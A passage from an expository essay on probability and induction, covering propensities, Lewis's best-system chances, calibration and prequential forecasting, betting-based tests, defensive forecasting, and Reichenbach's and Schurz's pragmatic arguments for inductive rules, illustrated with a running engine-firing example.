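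The best-system account is more flexible than finite frequentism. If a coin lands heads in 5,067 of 10,000 tosses, the best system may still assign heads a chance of exactly 1/2, because that is simpler and fits almost as well. It can also assign chances to a device used only once, by applying laws that hold for many other things. Defenders say the account makes the Principal Principle less mysterious, because the chances stay close to the actual frequencies.

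However, the pattern includes the trials we want to forecast. Suppose that the engine's twenty firings are all that ever happens, that the first ten succeeded, and that the best system takes the overall frequency of success as the chance on each trial. If the chance is 0.75, then exactly 15 of the twenty firings succeed, so exactly five of the next ten do. Someone who knows the chance therefore knows that the next ten won't all succeed. But the Principal Principle requires them to have a credence of 0.75^10, or 5.6%, that all ten will, because that is the probability of ten successes in ten independent trials with a chance of 0.75.

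Lewis called this kind of contradiction the "big bad bug" in his theory. It arises because futures that would have made the chances different still have some chance of occurring. In 1994, following suggestions by Hall and Michael Thau, he amended the principle so that the credence should equal the chance of the outcome *given that the theory of chance is true*. In the example, the chance of ten more successes given that exactly 15 of the twenty firings succeed is zero, so the contradiction disappears.

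In the real world, the best system covers an enormous number of events, and the next ten firings of one engine will hardly ever affect it, so the amended principle gives almost the same credences as the original. But the best system still depends on the future as a whole, and the first ten firings are in the past. To infer the chance from the record, a best-system theorist has to assume that the rest of the pattern resembles the part already observed, which is Hume's uniformity principle again. A propensity theorist has to make a similar assumption, that the engine's tendency will last.

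Propensity theorists explain a run of successes by the engine's tendency to fire, which helps to produce them. On the best-system account, the successes are part of what makes the chance high, so critics object that the chance can't also explain them. The account's defenders answer that scientists explain an event by fitting it into a simple general pattern. But even if they are right, a pattern that partly consists of the next ten outcomes gives no independent reason to expect them.

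### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 Paul Humphreys argued that propensities can't be probabilities, because tendencies work only forwards in time, while conditional probabilities work in both directions. In one example, a source emits a photon towards a half-silvered mirror. The photon has a propensity of 0.8 to reach the mirror and, if it does, a propensity of 0.5 to pass through. A photon that misses the mirror can't pass through.

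Of every 100 photons, on average 80 reach the mirror and 40 pass through it. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that a photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 40/40, or 1. Of the 60 that don't pass through, 40 reach the mirror, so the probability that a photon reached it, given that it didn't pass through, is 40/60, or 2/3.

If these conditional probabilities are propensities, the propensity to reach the mirror should be 0.8 whether or not the photon later passes through, because a later event can't strengthen or weaken an earlier tendency. But the axioms require it to be 1 if the photon passes through and 2/3 if it doesn't.

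Philosophers have responded in several ways:

- Some interpret every conditional propensity from the moment of emission. At that moment, the set-up has a propensity of 0.4 to produce a photon that reaches the mirror and passes through, and a propensity of zero to produce one that passes through without reaching it. The conditional probability of 1 is just 0.4 divided by 0.4, and doesn't describe an influence of the later event on the earlier one.
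- Long-run theorists can say that the set-up tends to produce a series in which every photon that passes through has also reached the mirror. This is a fact about frequencies, which have no direction in time.
- Fetzer, with Donald Nute, accepted that propensities don't follow the standard axioms and developed a different calculus for them.
- Suárez, in *Propensities and pragmatism* (2013), rejects the assumption that propensities are probabilities and returns to Peirce. On this view, a propensity is a property of the set-up that shows itself in probabilities, much as fragility shows itself in breaking without being the same thing as breaking.

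The first response keeps the standard mathematics, but it makes the conditional probability a ratio of two tendencies rather than a tendency in its own right. Suárez's view avoids the conflict more completely, but it requires a further account of the probabilities in which the propensity shows itself. Lewis would have rejected Fetzer's approach for chances, because the Principal Principle makes chances equal to certain reasonable credences, and reasonable credences obey the axioms.

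The paradox causes little trouble for a forecast from a known propensity, because the forecast runs forwards in time, from the set-up to its outcomes. Inferring the propensity from the record runs backwards. After ten draws, all white, the probability that D'Agostini chose the box with five white balls is 89.8%, but the draws don't give that box a tendency to have been chosen earlier. As D'Agostini says, the probability of a box's composition has no propensity interpretation. So even a convinced propensity theorist needs credences to learn from the record.

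### What propensities add to a forecast

Unlike limiting frequencies, propensities can explain why frequencies are often stable. If an engine has fired in 950 of 1,000 trials, with no sign of a trend, a constant propensity near 0.95 would explain both the frequency and its stability. The explanation is weak if it means only that the engine fires often because it tends to fire often. It is stronger if engineers can identify what the tendency depends on, such as ignition quality and fuel pressure, and predict how the frequency will change when they alter these factors.

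This kind of knowledge can improve a forecast from a short record. In Appleby's roulette example, Alice's argument from a single spin becomes valid if she knows that every wheel on the market is either fair or a trick wheel that always stops at 10. Her wheel stopped at 11, so it must be fair.

Suppose engineers know that every engine of this type has either a sound valve, which gives it a propensity of 0.99 to fire on each trial, or a cracked one, which gives it a propensity of 0.5. If the two are equally probable at the start, ten successes raise the probability of a sound valve to 99.9%, and the probability of ten more successes is 90%. Someone who initially thought that nine valves in ten were cracked would still arrive at about 90%. The choice of prior hardly matters here because the engineers have already ruled out propensities such as 0.8 and 0.9, which would have made the first ten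 successes unsurprising but ten more doubtful.

The engineers must have learned about the valves from other tests, and they assume that neither kind of valve will change during the next ten firings. If they also discover that the igniter carries only ten charges and nobody has refilled it, they should expect the eleventh firing to fail. The first ten firings would have succeeded with either ten charges or a thousand, so the engineers could not have predicted the failure from the record alone.

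## Judging forecasts by how they turn out

A probability for the next trial can come from a prior, from an engineer's knowledge of valves, or from a guess. Some statisticians and philosophers set aside where it came from, treat it as a forecast, and judge the forecaster by comparing a long series of forecasts with their outcomes. This scores past forecasts, but we still need a reason to rely on the next one.

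### Dawid's prequential approach

The British statistician Philip Dawid called his version of this idea "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". He told Vovk and Shafer (2023), in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, that it grew out of meetings with doctors who wanted to use statistics in clinical decisions. The discussions turned to probabilistic predictions, and Dawid began to ask how to test them.

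Before each trial, the forecaster announces a probability of success, then sees the result before making the next forecast. An evaluator compares the announced probabilities with the results and ignores everything else, including the model behind the forecasts and what the forecaster would have announced if the earlier results had been different. Dawid doesn't think there are true probabilities in nature for the forecasts to match. He says, "I think there's just data," and rejects the idea of a "data generating process."

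One test of forecasts is calibration. If a calibrated forecaster often announces a 70% chance of success, success follows on about 70% of those occasions. Another test is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Both tests need a series of forecasts. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, remarks that a meteorologist who announces an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry need not be ashamed, but a year of such forecasts shows how good the meteorologist is.

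The next table shows the scores of four forecasters on the ten successes of the running example. One applies Laplace's rule to "hits", the label from Goodman's riddle for a success up to trial ten and a failure afterwards.

| Forecaster | Sum of the ten forecasts | Brier score | Forecast for trial eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-half | 5.00 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Laplace's rule | 7.98 | 0.056 | 0.917 |
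| Laplace's rule applied to hits | 7.98 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| Straight rule, starting from one-half | 9.50 | 0.025 | 1 |

The straight rule scores best, but it implies that the outcome of trial eleven is certain, which few people would accept. The two users of Laplace's rule made identical forecasts for ten trials, so every scoring method gives them the same score, yet they now disagree almost completely.

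### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster has coherent probabilities for an endless series of trials and, before each trial, announces the probability of success given all the results so far. We then select infinitely many trials by a rule that uses only information available before each trial, such as "every trial with a forecast between 0.65 and 0.75". The forecaster must believe with probability 1 that, on the selected trials, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of success shrinks to zero.

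The error on a trial is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error on each trial is zero, whatever happened on earlier trials. Errors on different trials are therefore uncorrelated and tend to cancel. The average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 trials and 0.005 for 10,000. This holds even if the trials are not IID or exchangeable.

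But this certainty is not evidence that the forecasts are good, because it comes from the probabilities we want to test. Suppose Ann is sure that an engine's trials are independent and that each succeeds with probability 0.7, while Bob is equally sure that the probability is 0.4. Each gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. If the engine fires on half of its trials in the long run, neither is calibrated.

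Dawid wrote that the theorem has "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. After 10,000 forecasts of 0.7 and only 5,000 successes, any outsider would advise Ann to lower her forecasts. But to remain coherent, she must still announce 0.7 on the next trial. She can change her forecasts only in ways that her initial probabilities allowed for, and she initially assigned every other success rate a probability of zero.

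The theorem also relies on feedback. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) concluded that coherent forecasters always expect to be calibrated if they know all previous outcomes when they make each forecast, but that this requires further conditions if they don't. After ten successes in ten trials, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives success a probability of 11/12 on each of the next 1,000 trials. If all these forecasts have to be made today, the forecaster expects the actual frequency to differ from 11/12 by about 0.08, the standard deviation of the unknown success rate. Forecasting more trials today would not reduce this error. With feedback after each trial, the forecasts would move towards the true rate and the expected error would shrink.

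### A series that defeats any fixed rule

In 1985 Dawid, David Oakes and Mark Schervish showed that no deterministic forecasting rule stays calibrated whatever happens. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) describes Dawid's construction, which works against any rule that turns a record into a forecast. It makes each trial succeed if the forecast is below one-half and fail if the forecast is one-half or more, so the forecasts are badly calibrated in both groups.

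Suppose a trial fails whenever Laplace's rule gives success a probability of at least 1/2, and succeeds otherwise. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first trial fails. The forecast drops to 1/3, so the second trial succeeds. It then returns to 1/2 and the third trial fails, then falls to 2/5 and the fourth succeeds. The results alternate forever, with a failure after every forecast of 1/2 and a success after every lower one.

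Oakes (1985) used a random version, in which the forecast a determines the trial's probability of success, f(a), which always differs from a. For example, f(a) could be 0.8 for forecasts up to one-half and 0.2 for higher ones. On the trials with forecast a, the frequency of success then approaches f(a) rather than a.

An engine could produce the series that defeats Laplace's rule without an adversary who knows the forecasts. The series is failure, success, failure, success, and so on, which could result from a fault that affects every other firing. Every deterministic rule has a series that defeats it. To rule out that series for a particular engine, the forecaster has to assume something about how the engine behaves.

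### Randomised forecasts

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated against any series by randomising. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and an adversary has to fix the outcome before the toss. The adversary then cannot make success follow 0.49 and failure follow 0.51, so over many trials success will be about equally frequent after both forecasts. If that frequency is near one-half, both forecasts are nearly calibrated. If it is 0.8, the forecaster can see that both were too low and announce higher numbers.

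Foster and Vohra's algorithm handles every forecast value in this way. As the series grows, the calibration error becomes small with high probability, whatever the outcomes. This probability refers only to the forecaster's random choices, so the only assumption about the outcomes is that they can't depend on a choice the forecaster hasn't made yet.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a simpler method, which calculates a forecast from past errors and then rounds it at random to a nearby point on a grid. On a grid of twentieths, 0.89 would become 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which gives 0.89 on average. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of forecasts, so making it ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many forecasts. This guarantee is useless for the ten forecasts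 in the running example.

A randomising forecaster can also be calibrated without having learned much. If a series alternates between failure and success, forecasts that stay close to one-half would be calibrated, even though anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict every trial.

### Betting against the forecasts

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk test forecasts by betting against them, in what they call game-theoretic probability. The game has three players, Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. Before each trial, Forecaster announces a probability p, which is the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the trial succeeds. Skeptic decides how many tickets to buy or sell at that price, and Reality then determines the outcome. If Skeptic buys s tickets, with a negative s for sales, then

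new capital = old capital + s × (y − p),

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Skeptic starts with £1 and may never risk going into debt.

If the outcomes follow the probability distribution behind the forecasts, the probability that Skeptic ever turns £1 into £C is at most 1/C. So if Skeptic turns £1 into £100, either something with at most a 1% chance has happened or the forecasts are bad. Skeptic has to place each bet before seeing the outcome, since anyone can find winning bets afterwards.

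In the running example, suppose Skeptic starts with £1 and stakes everything on success every time. Against someone who always announces one-half, the money doubles ten times to £1,024, which counts strongly against that forecaster. Against a constant forecast of 0.9, it grows to only £2.87. Against Laplace's rule, it grows to £11, because the rule gave ten successes a probability of 1/11.

A single failure would have ruined this Skeptic, so a more cautious one might use Laplace's rule to decide how much to stake. Betting this way against the constant forecast of one-half, Skeptic would have £93 after ten successes. The straight rule is easy to bet against because, once it gives success a probability of 1, a ticket that pays out on failure costs nothing. Skeptic can take any number of these tickets without risk, and one failure will bring in as much money as Skeptic likes.

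Any significance test of the forecasts is equivalent to some way of betting against them. Jean Ville, who found the flaw in von Mises's collectives, proved that if a distribution gives some event a probability below ε, Skeptic has a strategy that turns £1 into more than 1/ε pounds whenever that event happens. But betting tests a forecaster only on the trials so far. The two users of Laplace's rule disagree about trial eleven, yet after ten trials every betting strategy has earned the same amount against both of them.

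### Defensive forecasting

Forecaster can also use the betting game to choose probabilities. Vovk and colleagues first presented this method, defensive forecasting, in 2005. Suppose Skeptic has to announce before each trial how many tickets to buy or sell at every possible price, and that this number changes continuously with the price. If Skeptic would buy tickets at prices below 0.6, sell them at prices above 0.6 and do nothing at exactly 0.6, Forecaster announces 0.6. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster announces 1, and if Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster announces 0. In all three cases Skeptic can't gain, whatever the outcome.

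Forecaster can therefore choose a betting strategy that would detect poor calibration, imagine that Skeptic is using it, and announce forecasts that keep it from making money. The forecasts will then pass that test on any series of outcomes. This holds even against Dawid's adversary, which seems to be a counterexample. Against it, the forecasts approach one-half, some just above and some just below, and success always follows the lower ones. Only someone who could tell apart forecasts as close as 0.4999 and 0.5001 would notice this pattern, and the continuity condition excludes bets that depend on such small differences.

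Vovk and colleagues compared one of these algorithms with Laplace's rule on a computer. For the first 1,000 trials, which had a success probability of one-half, the two gave almost the same forecasts. The next 1,000 trials were all failures and the last 1,000 all successes. The defensive algorithm's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the failures began. When the successes began, they started to rise but stalled around one-half, as would have been appropriate if the original rate had returned. Laplace's rule weights all past trials equally, so it would have given a forecast of about 0.25 after the 1,000 failures and 0.5 after the 1,000 successes.

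Forecasts can score well even if every one of them is wrong. In the simplest case, which Perdomo and Recht consider, a forecaster aims only to make the average forecast match the average outcome. The forecaster can announce 0 for the first trial and then repeat each outcome as the next forecast. After T trials, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. After ten straight successes, for example, they differ by 0.1, and the forecast for the eleventh trial is 1. If successes and failures alternate, starting with a success, every forecast is wrong, but the averages are equal after every even-numbered trial.

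The same trick works for coverage. Suppose an engineer must announce an upper limit for the time each engine takes to reach full thrust, and wants the limits to hold 95% of the time. The engineer can announce an impossibly long time for nineteen firings out of twenty and an impossibly short one for the twentieth. The limits will hold exactly 95% of the time, even if the engineer never examines an engine.

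Perdomo and Recht conclude that the algorithm and the assumption that past rates indicate future ones are "effectively independent". The guarantees apply to the scores of forecasts already made, for any series. The quality of the next forecast depends on whether the process stays stable, which we can't determine from the record.

### Höltgen's prediction methods

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a general account of probability, in which every probability is the output of a prediction method. Each method has an abstraction, which picks out some features of the situation, and a predictor, which turns those features into a number. A rain forecaster measures temperature and air pressure and feeds the figures into a computer model. A gambler treats a twenty-sided die as symmetrical, ignores the table and the croupier,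 and gives each face a probability of 1/20.

The gambler's number also depends on a choice of what to ignore, even though it looks objective. Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon had a different method for the same wheel. In the 1960s they built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than chance, and used it in casinos. Similarly, when doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they were presumably looking up the frequency for women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors could have used other features or another table of frequencies.

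This changes the reference class problem, because Höltgen doesn't think each case has one correct class or one correct probability. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of events, so people should choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the set they care about.

Höltgen calls forecasts p₁, …, p_d of d events calibrated if their sum equals the number of those events that happen. The definition applies to finite sets, so it involves no limit, and the forecasts don't have to be equal. For example, three forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 are calibrated if exactly two of the three events occur. The usual definition applies this condition separately to the forecasts of 10%, the forecasts of 20%, and so on.

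Höltgen's main example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of inconvenience, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. If the probability of rain is p, the expected inconvenience is 1 − p with an umbrella and 3p without. These are equal at p = 0.25, so taking the umbrella is better when the forecast is above 0.25.

Suppose that over 100 days the forecast is 10% on 60 days and 60% on the other 40, and that both groups are calibrated, so it rains on 6 of the 60 days and 24 of the 40. Someone who follows the 0.25 rule gets wet on 6 days, for a loss of 18, and carries an unnecessary umbrella on 16 days, for a loss of 16. The total loss of 34 equals the expected loss calculated in advance from the forecasts, 60 × 3 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.4. Always carrying an umbrella would have led to a loss of 70, and never carrying one to a loss of 90.

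Höltgen proves in general that if forecasts are calibrated on each set of events that matter equally to a person, the sum of the expected utilities equals the total utility the person receives. Maximising expected utility over a finite number of decisions is then the best of the policies for which this calibration holds. This partly answers Salmon's question of why long-run probabilities should guide short-run choices, because it requires neither an endless series nor a true probability for any single day.

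Calibration doesn't help much with Peirce's single draw for eternal happiness. No forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be exactly calibrated on one event, and Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few very important decisions. Calibration also becomes harder to achieve as we compare more policies. There are 2^100 ways to take or leave an umbrella over 100 days, and forecasts would have to predict each day's weather perfectly to give the loss from every one of them.

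The calibration condition also gives a reason to obey the axioms of probability, as van Fraassen argued in 1983. In his example, someone in Toronto consults an almanac and gives precipitation a probability of 1/5, then looks out at a cold, overcast December sky and gives snow 1/3. Snow is precipitation, so if it snows on a third of such days, there is precipitation on at least a third of them, and the two forecasts can't both be calibrated on the same days. Still, the axioms only connect forecasts with each other, so obeying them doesn't make the forecasts accurate.

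### From past calibration to future calibration

For a decision we need forecasts that will be calibrated, and the record tells us only which ones have been. Höltgen's argument for the step from past to future is a version of Williams's counting argument. Consider a population of N forecasts with their outcomes, and all the possible samples of d forecasts from it. The calibration error of a set is its average forecast minus its frequency of success. By Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement, the proportion of samples with an error at least ε below the population's is at most

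exp(−dε²/2).

Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average in the whole population. A sample is misleading if its average error is below 0.05, so ε = 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

| Forecasts in the sample | Largest possible share of misleading samples |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 200 | 10.5% |
| 267 | 5.0% |
| 500 | 0.36% |

Höltgen gives the figure for 200 forecasts as less than 10%, which is slightly too low. The bound is too weak to help for ten forecasts but is strong for 500. Like Bernoulli's theorem, however, it takes the true error as given, so 0.36% is not the probability that a method with a good record is badly calibrated.

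Williams's critics would object here too, because past forecasts are not a random sample of past and future ones. Höltgen acknowledges that the argument doesn't solve the problem of induction. It applies to sets that we can reasonably regard as samples from the same population, and whether we can depends on our reasons for thinking the sample unbiased. Van Fraassen had made a similar proviso. A forecaster who puts every day in the right class, and knows the correct frequency of rain in each class, will be perfectly calibrated unless the forecaster is "just plain unlucky" and the days that come along are unrepresentative.

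### What calibration is worth

Perdomo and Recht think that calibration is useful mainly for communication. If a forecaster is calibrated, people who hear "70 percent" know how often such events have happened. But "beyond this property of shared interpretation", they write, "calibration doesn't mean much". In their example, a constant forecast of one-half is perfectly calibrated for a random series with equal numbers of ones and zeros, but it doesn't distinguish one trial from another.

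In the umbrella example, it rained on 30 of the 100 days, so a forecaster who announced 30% every day would also have been perfectly calibrated. Because 30% is above 0.25, everyone who followed this forecast would have carried an umbrella every day, at a cost of 70 instead of 34. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the constant forecast and 0.15 for the more varied ones, because it depends on how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones as well as on calibration.

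Grouping forecasts by their value can also hide mistakes. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days: will it rain, will it rain or snow, and will it rain, snow or hail? The answers are always 30%, 50% and 30%. It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and it hails on 10 others. Of the 200 forecasts of 30%, 60 come true, as do 50 of the 100 forecasts of 50%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts for rain were 30 percentage points too high, those for "rain, snow or hail" were 30 points too low, and "rain, snow or hail" was given a lower probability than "rain or snow".

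Höltgen accepts that calibration isn't enough, but gives three reasons why it is valuable for decisions. First, someone who takes the best action according to a calibrated forecast will do better than someone who does the opposite, even if the forecast is only the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). Second, between two forecasters who are equally good at telling wet days from dry ones, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. Third, calibrated forecasts let people work out what a policy will cost before they adopt it. The constant forecast of 30% leads to an expensive policy, but it gives the correct cost, 70, in advance.

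The third point matters most to people who can't see the forecaster's record. Suppose another forecaster announces 20% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. These forecasts are badly calibrated, and anyone who applied the 0.25 rule to them would never carry an umbrella, at a cost of 90. Someone who had studied the record would take an umbrella whenever the forecast was 20%, at no cost. People who can see the record can correct poor calibration, but they can't extract information that the forecasts never contained. Calibration lets everyone else act on the number as it stands. This is close to what Perdomo and Recht mean by communication, so the two sides disagree less than their statements suggest.

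### Forecasting the next ten trials together

Nearly all these results concern forecasts one step ahead. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that the theory changes a lot if someone forecasts a week ahead every day, because the results then depend on assumptions about the underlying process. He called this an important problem and said he didn't know what to do with it.

The running example has the same difficulty. Suppose 120 engines have each succeeded ten times, and a forecaster gives each of their next ten firings a probability of 11/12. If 1,100 of those 1,200 firings succeed, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated on single firings, whichever engines the 100 failures belong to. If ten engines fail all ten firings, the other 110 engines, or 92%, have ten more successes. If 100 engines fail once each, only 20 engines, or 17%, have ten more successes.

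Datta and colleagues make the related point that good calibration in a series of forecasts doesn't guarantee that they come from a coherent joint distribution. A forecaster with an explicit rule can get a joint probability by multiplying successive forecasts, but the product may be absurd. For example, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last outcome keeps its average error near zero on every series, but after ten successes it gives ten more successes a probability of 1.

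To test a forecast of 52% for ten more successes, we need many blocks of ten firings, because each block provides only one outcome. With the 120 engines, 52% would be calibrated if about 63 had ten more successes. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and argues that calibration in the limit is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event.

Even many blocks help only if the next block resembles them. Suppose a manufacturer has fired 500 engines ten times each, and its 5,000 forecasts were well calibrated. If those forecasts were a random sample from a population with an average error of 0.2, the chance of seeing an error below 0.05 would be less than one in 10^24. But none of the forecasts was for an eleventh firing, so the manufacturer could not tell from them whether the igniters carry only ten charges.

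## Reasons to adopt a rule that cannot be proved reliable

If Hume was right, nobody can prove that a forecasting method will go on working, however well calibrated it has been. But it can be reasonable to do something without proof that it will succeed. Reichenbach gave the example of a man with a grave disease whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but knows that nothing else could. The man has a good reason to choose the operation. Reichenbach argued in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book, that we have the same kind of reason to rely on observed frequencies.

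### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach used the straight rule to estimate a limiting relative frequency, revising the estimate after each trial. He argued as follows:

1. The aim of induction is to find series in which the frequency of an outcome approaches a limit.
2. We don't know whether a given series has a limit.
3. If it has one, then for any margin, however small, there is a trial after which the observed fraction always stays within that margin of the limit. Anyone who keeps using the straight rule will therefore get that close and stay there.
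4. If the series has no limit, no rule can find one.
5. So the straight rule will succeed if any rule can, and we lose nothing by using it.

The third step only spells out what a limit is, so it assumes nothing about nature. It still excludes some rules, such as always adding 0.1 to the observed fraction, which is bound to end up wrong by 0.1. Reichenbach compared a person who uses the straight rule to someone who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea, and who should cast the net even without knowing whether there are any fish.

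Reichenbach called such an estimate a "posit", meaning a wager. Someone who bets that a die will not land on one knows that the probability of winning is 5/6. Reichenbach called a posit "blind" when no such probability is known, as when someone sees ten successes and posits a limiting frequency of 1. A blind posit may be our best wager and still be a bad one. His argument therefore gives a reason for choosing an estimate but no probability that the estimate is close to the truth.

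The fourth step also needs care, because a series without a limit can still be predictable. Hájek's coin, whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length, has no limiting frequency, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every toss. Reichenbach discussed the similar case of a clairvoyant in a world where no frequencies converge. He replied that the frequency of the clairvoyant's correct predictions would converge to 1, so we could use induction to discover that the clairvoyant was reliable. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, objects that Reichenbach never showed how a rule could take advantage of every such predictor.

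### Rival rules with the same guarantee

Reichenbach's argument for the straight rule equally supports a rule that gives an estimate of 0 until trial one million and the observed fraction from then on. If the series has a limit, both rules will eventually get within any chosen margin of it and stay there. After ten successes in ten trials, however, the straight rule's estimate is 1 and the other rule's is 0.

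Reichenbach knew that the straight rule had rivals. He noted that we can add any correction to the observed fraction, as long as the correction shrinks to zero as the series goes on. Every rule in Carnap's family with a finite λ is of this kind. If f is the observed fraction after N trials, the correction is

λ(1/2 − f)/(N + λ).

After ten successes, this gives 0.917 for λ = 2 and 0.75 for λ = 10. Botting (2014), in *Probability and Rational Choice*, points out that for any value we want for the next trial, some rule with Reichenbach's guarantee gives it.

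Reichenbach preferred a correction of zero because it carried the "smallest risk". But a correction can either delay convergence, as in the rule that waits for a million trials, or speed it up, and we can't tell which it will do without knowing something about the limit. Suppose we use ten IID trials to estimate the success rate. If the true rate is 0.95, the straight rule has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.069, compared with 0.094 for Laplace's rule. If the true rate is 0.5, Laplace's rule does better, with an error of 0.132 compared with 0.158 for the straight rule.

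Reichenbach also thought that the choice between these rules didn't matter much, since they all lead to the same value in the end. This is fair for estimating a limit, but someone forecasting trials eleven to twenty can't wait for the rules to converge. Reichenbach admitted that a series might converge too late for any human being to notice, and suggested replacing the mathematical limit with a "practical limit", a value that the frequency approaches closely enough within a humanly observable stretch of trials. But the argument doesn't establish how long that stretch is or whether ten trials are enough. Even if ten are enough and we have found the exact limit, the next ten trials can still turn out in any of 1,024 ways.

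Botting accepts the straight rule for estimating long-run frequencies but not for forecasting the next trial, because it would imply certainty after a single observation. A forecast also needs what Carnap called a logical factor, a starting weight for each possible outcome, which counts for less as observations accumulate. The forecaster therefore still has to choose a prior.

### Salmon's criteria

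Salmon, who had been Reichenbach's student, tried in the 1960s to exclude the rival rules. He first required that the estimates for a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes never be negative and always add up to 1. This excludes the rule of adding 1/N to the fraction observed in N trials. After seven successes in ten trials, that rule gives 0.8 for success and 0.4 for failure, which add up to 1.2. But the requirement doesn't exclude Laplace's rule, which gives 8/12 and 4/12.

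Salmon's second requirement, linguistic invariance, was that an estimate must not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions we use. Laplace's rule appears to violate this. After 7 successes in 10 trials, it estimates the probability of success as 8/12, but splitting failures into ignition and fuel failures lowers the estimate to 8/13. The straight rule gives 7/10 under either description.

These requirements still don't single out the straight rule. Suppose a forecaster adds two imaginary trials to the record, one a success and the other split equally between the two types of failure. The estimate for success is then 8/12 whether or not we distinguish the types. Another rule that passes both tests uses the fraction of successes in the second half of the record. It also has Reichenbach's guarantee, because this fraction equals twice the fraction for the whole record minus the fraction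 for the first half. If the series has a limit, both of those fractions approach it, so the second-half fraction does too. But after five failures followed by five successes, this rule gives 1, while the straight rule gives 0.5. To exclude it, we would have to require that order make no difference, which is close to assuming exchangeability.

Goodman's labels create a worse problem, because the straight rule itself violates linguistic invariance if we allow them. Suppose a "hit" is a success in the first ten trials or a failure in any later trial. After ten successes, the rule gives a limiting frequency of 1 for both successes and hits. Salmon responded by restricting the rule to properties that people can learn to recognise from examples. We can see that an engine has fired without knowing the number of the trial, but we need that number to identify a hit. The restriction is clear, but it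 needs a further argument that the properties we can recognise are the ones whose frequencies will continue.

### Induction on many series

Reichenbach also improved on the observed fraction by comparing many series. When he wrote, chemists had melted almost every substance by heating it enough, but not carbon. The straight rule, applied to experiments on carbon alone, implies that carbon never melts. Chemists nevertheless believed that it would melt at a higher temperature, because the other substances had melted.

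Comparing series can also turn a blind posit into one with a probability. In another of his examples, there are three urns in which 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4 of the balls are white. Someone picks an urn without knowing which it is and draws four balls, putting each one back. Three are white, so the straight rule gives 3/4. If each urn was equally likely to be picked, the probability that this one has 3/4 white balls is 27/46, or 59%. The probability that the next ball is white, averaged over the three urns, is 29/46, or 63%.

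But the new figures depend on assumptions about the urns. If we had learned from earlier draws how often people pick each urn, relying on that higher-level frequency would be another blind posit. Reichenbach accepted that at least one blind posit always remains. For the engine, we could look at how often other engines with ten successes had ten more, but we would then have to posit that this frequency will continue.

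### Schurz's prediction game

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has turned Reichenbach's idea about the clairvoyant into a mathematical argument. He distinguishes object-level induction, which predicts events from past events, from meta-induction, which combines the forecasts of other predictors according to their past success.

Bakshi describes the setting as a prediction game with a finite pool of predictors, which can include statisticians, astrologers and clairvoyants. In each round, every predictor announces a number from 0 to 1. The meta-inductivist sees these forecasts, then announces its own before the event. A loss function measures the error of each forecast, for example as its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A predictor's success rate is 1 minus its average loss.

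The simplest strategy, imitating whichever predictor has the best record so far, can fail badly. Suppose one predictor always announces success and another always announces failure, and the imitator follows the first whenever they are tied. If the outcomes alternate, starting with a failure, the imitator is wrong every time, even though each predictor is right half the time.

Schurz's preferred strategy instead takes a weighted average of the forecasts. Each predictor's weight is the amount by which its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own, or zero if it doesn't. If the meta-inductivist has a success rate of 0.7 and three predictors have rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the predictors' weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If they forecast 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for the next trial, the meta-inductivist announces (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6)/0.3 = 0.8. With m predictors, the meta-inductivist's success rate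 after n rounds is at most √(m/n) below the best predictor's, whatever events occur.

A different choice of weights gives a smaller bound. Each predictor starts with a weight of 1, and after each round we multiply its weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in that round and η is a positive number fixed in advance. Let A be the meta-inductivist's total loss after n rounds and B the best predictor's. The total weight of the pool is then at least exp(−ηB), the weight of the best predictor. It is also at most m × exp(−ηA + nη²/8), because it starts at m, and in a round where the meta-inductivist loses ℓ it is multiplied by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). Putting these together gives

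A − B ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

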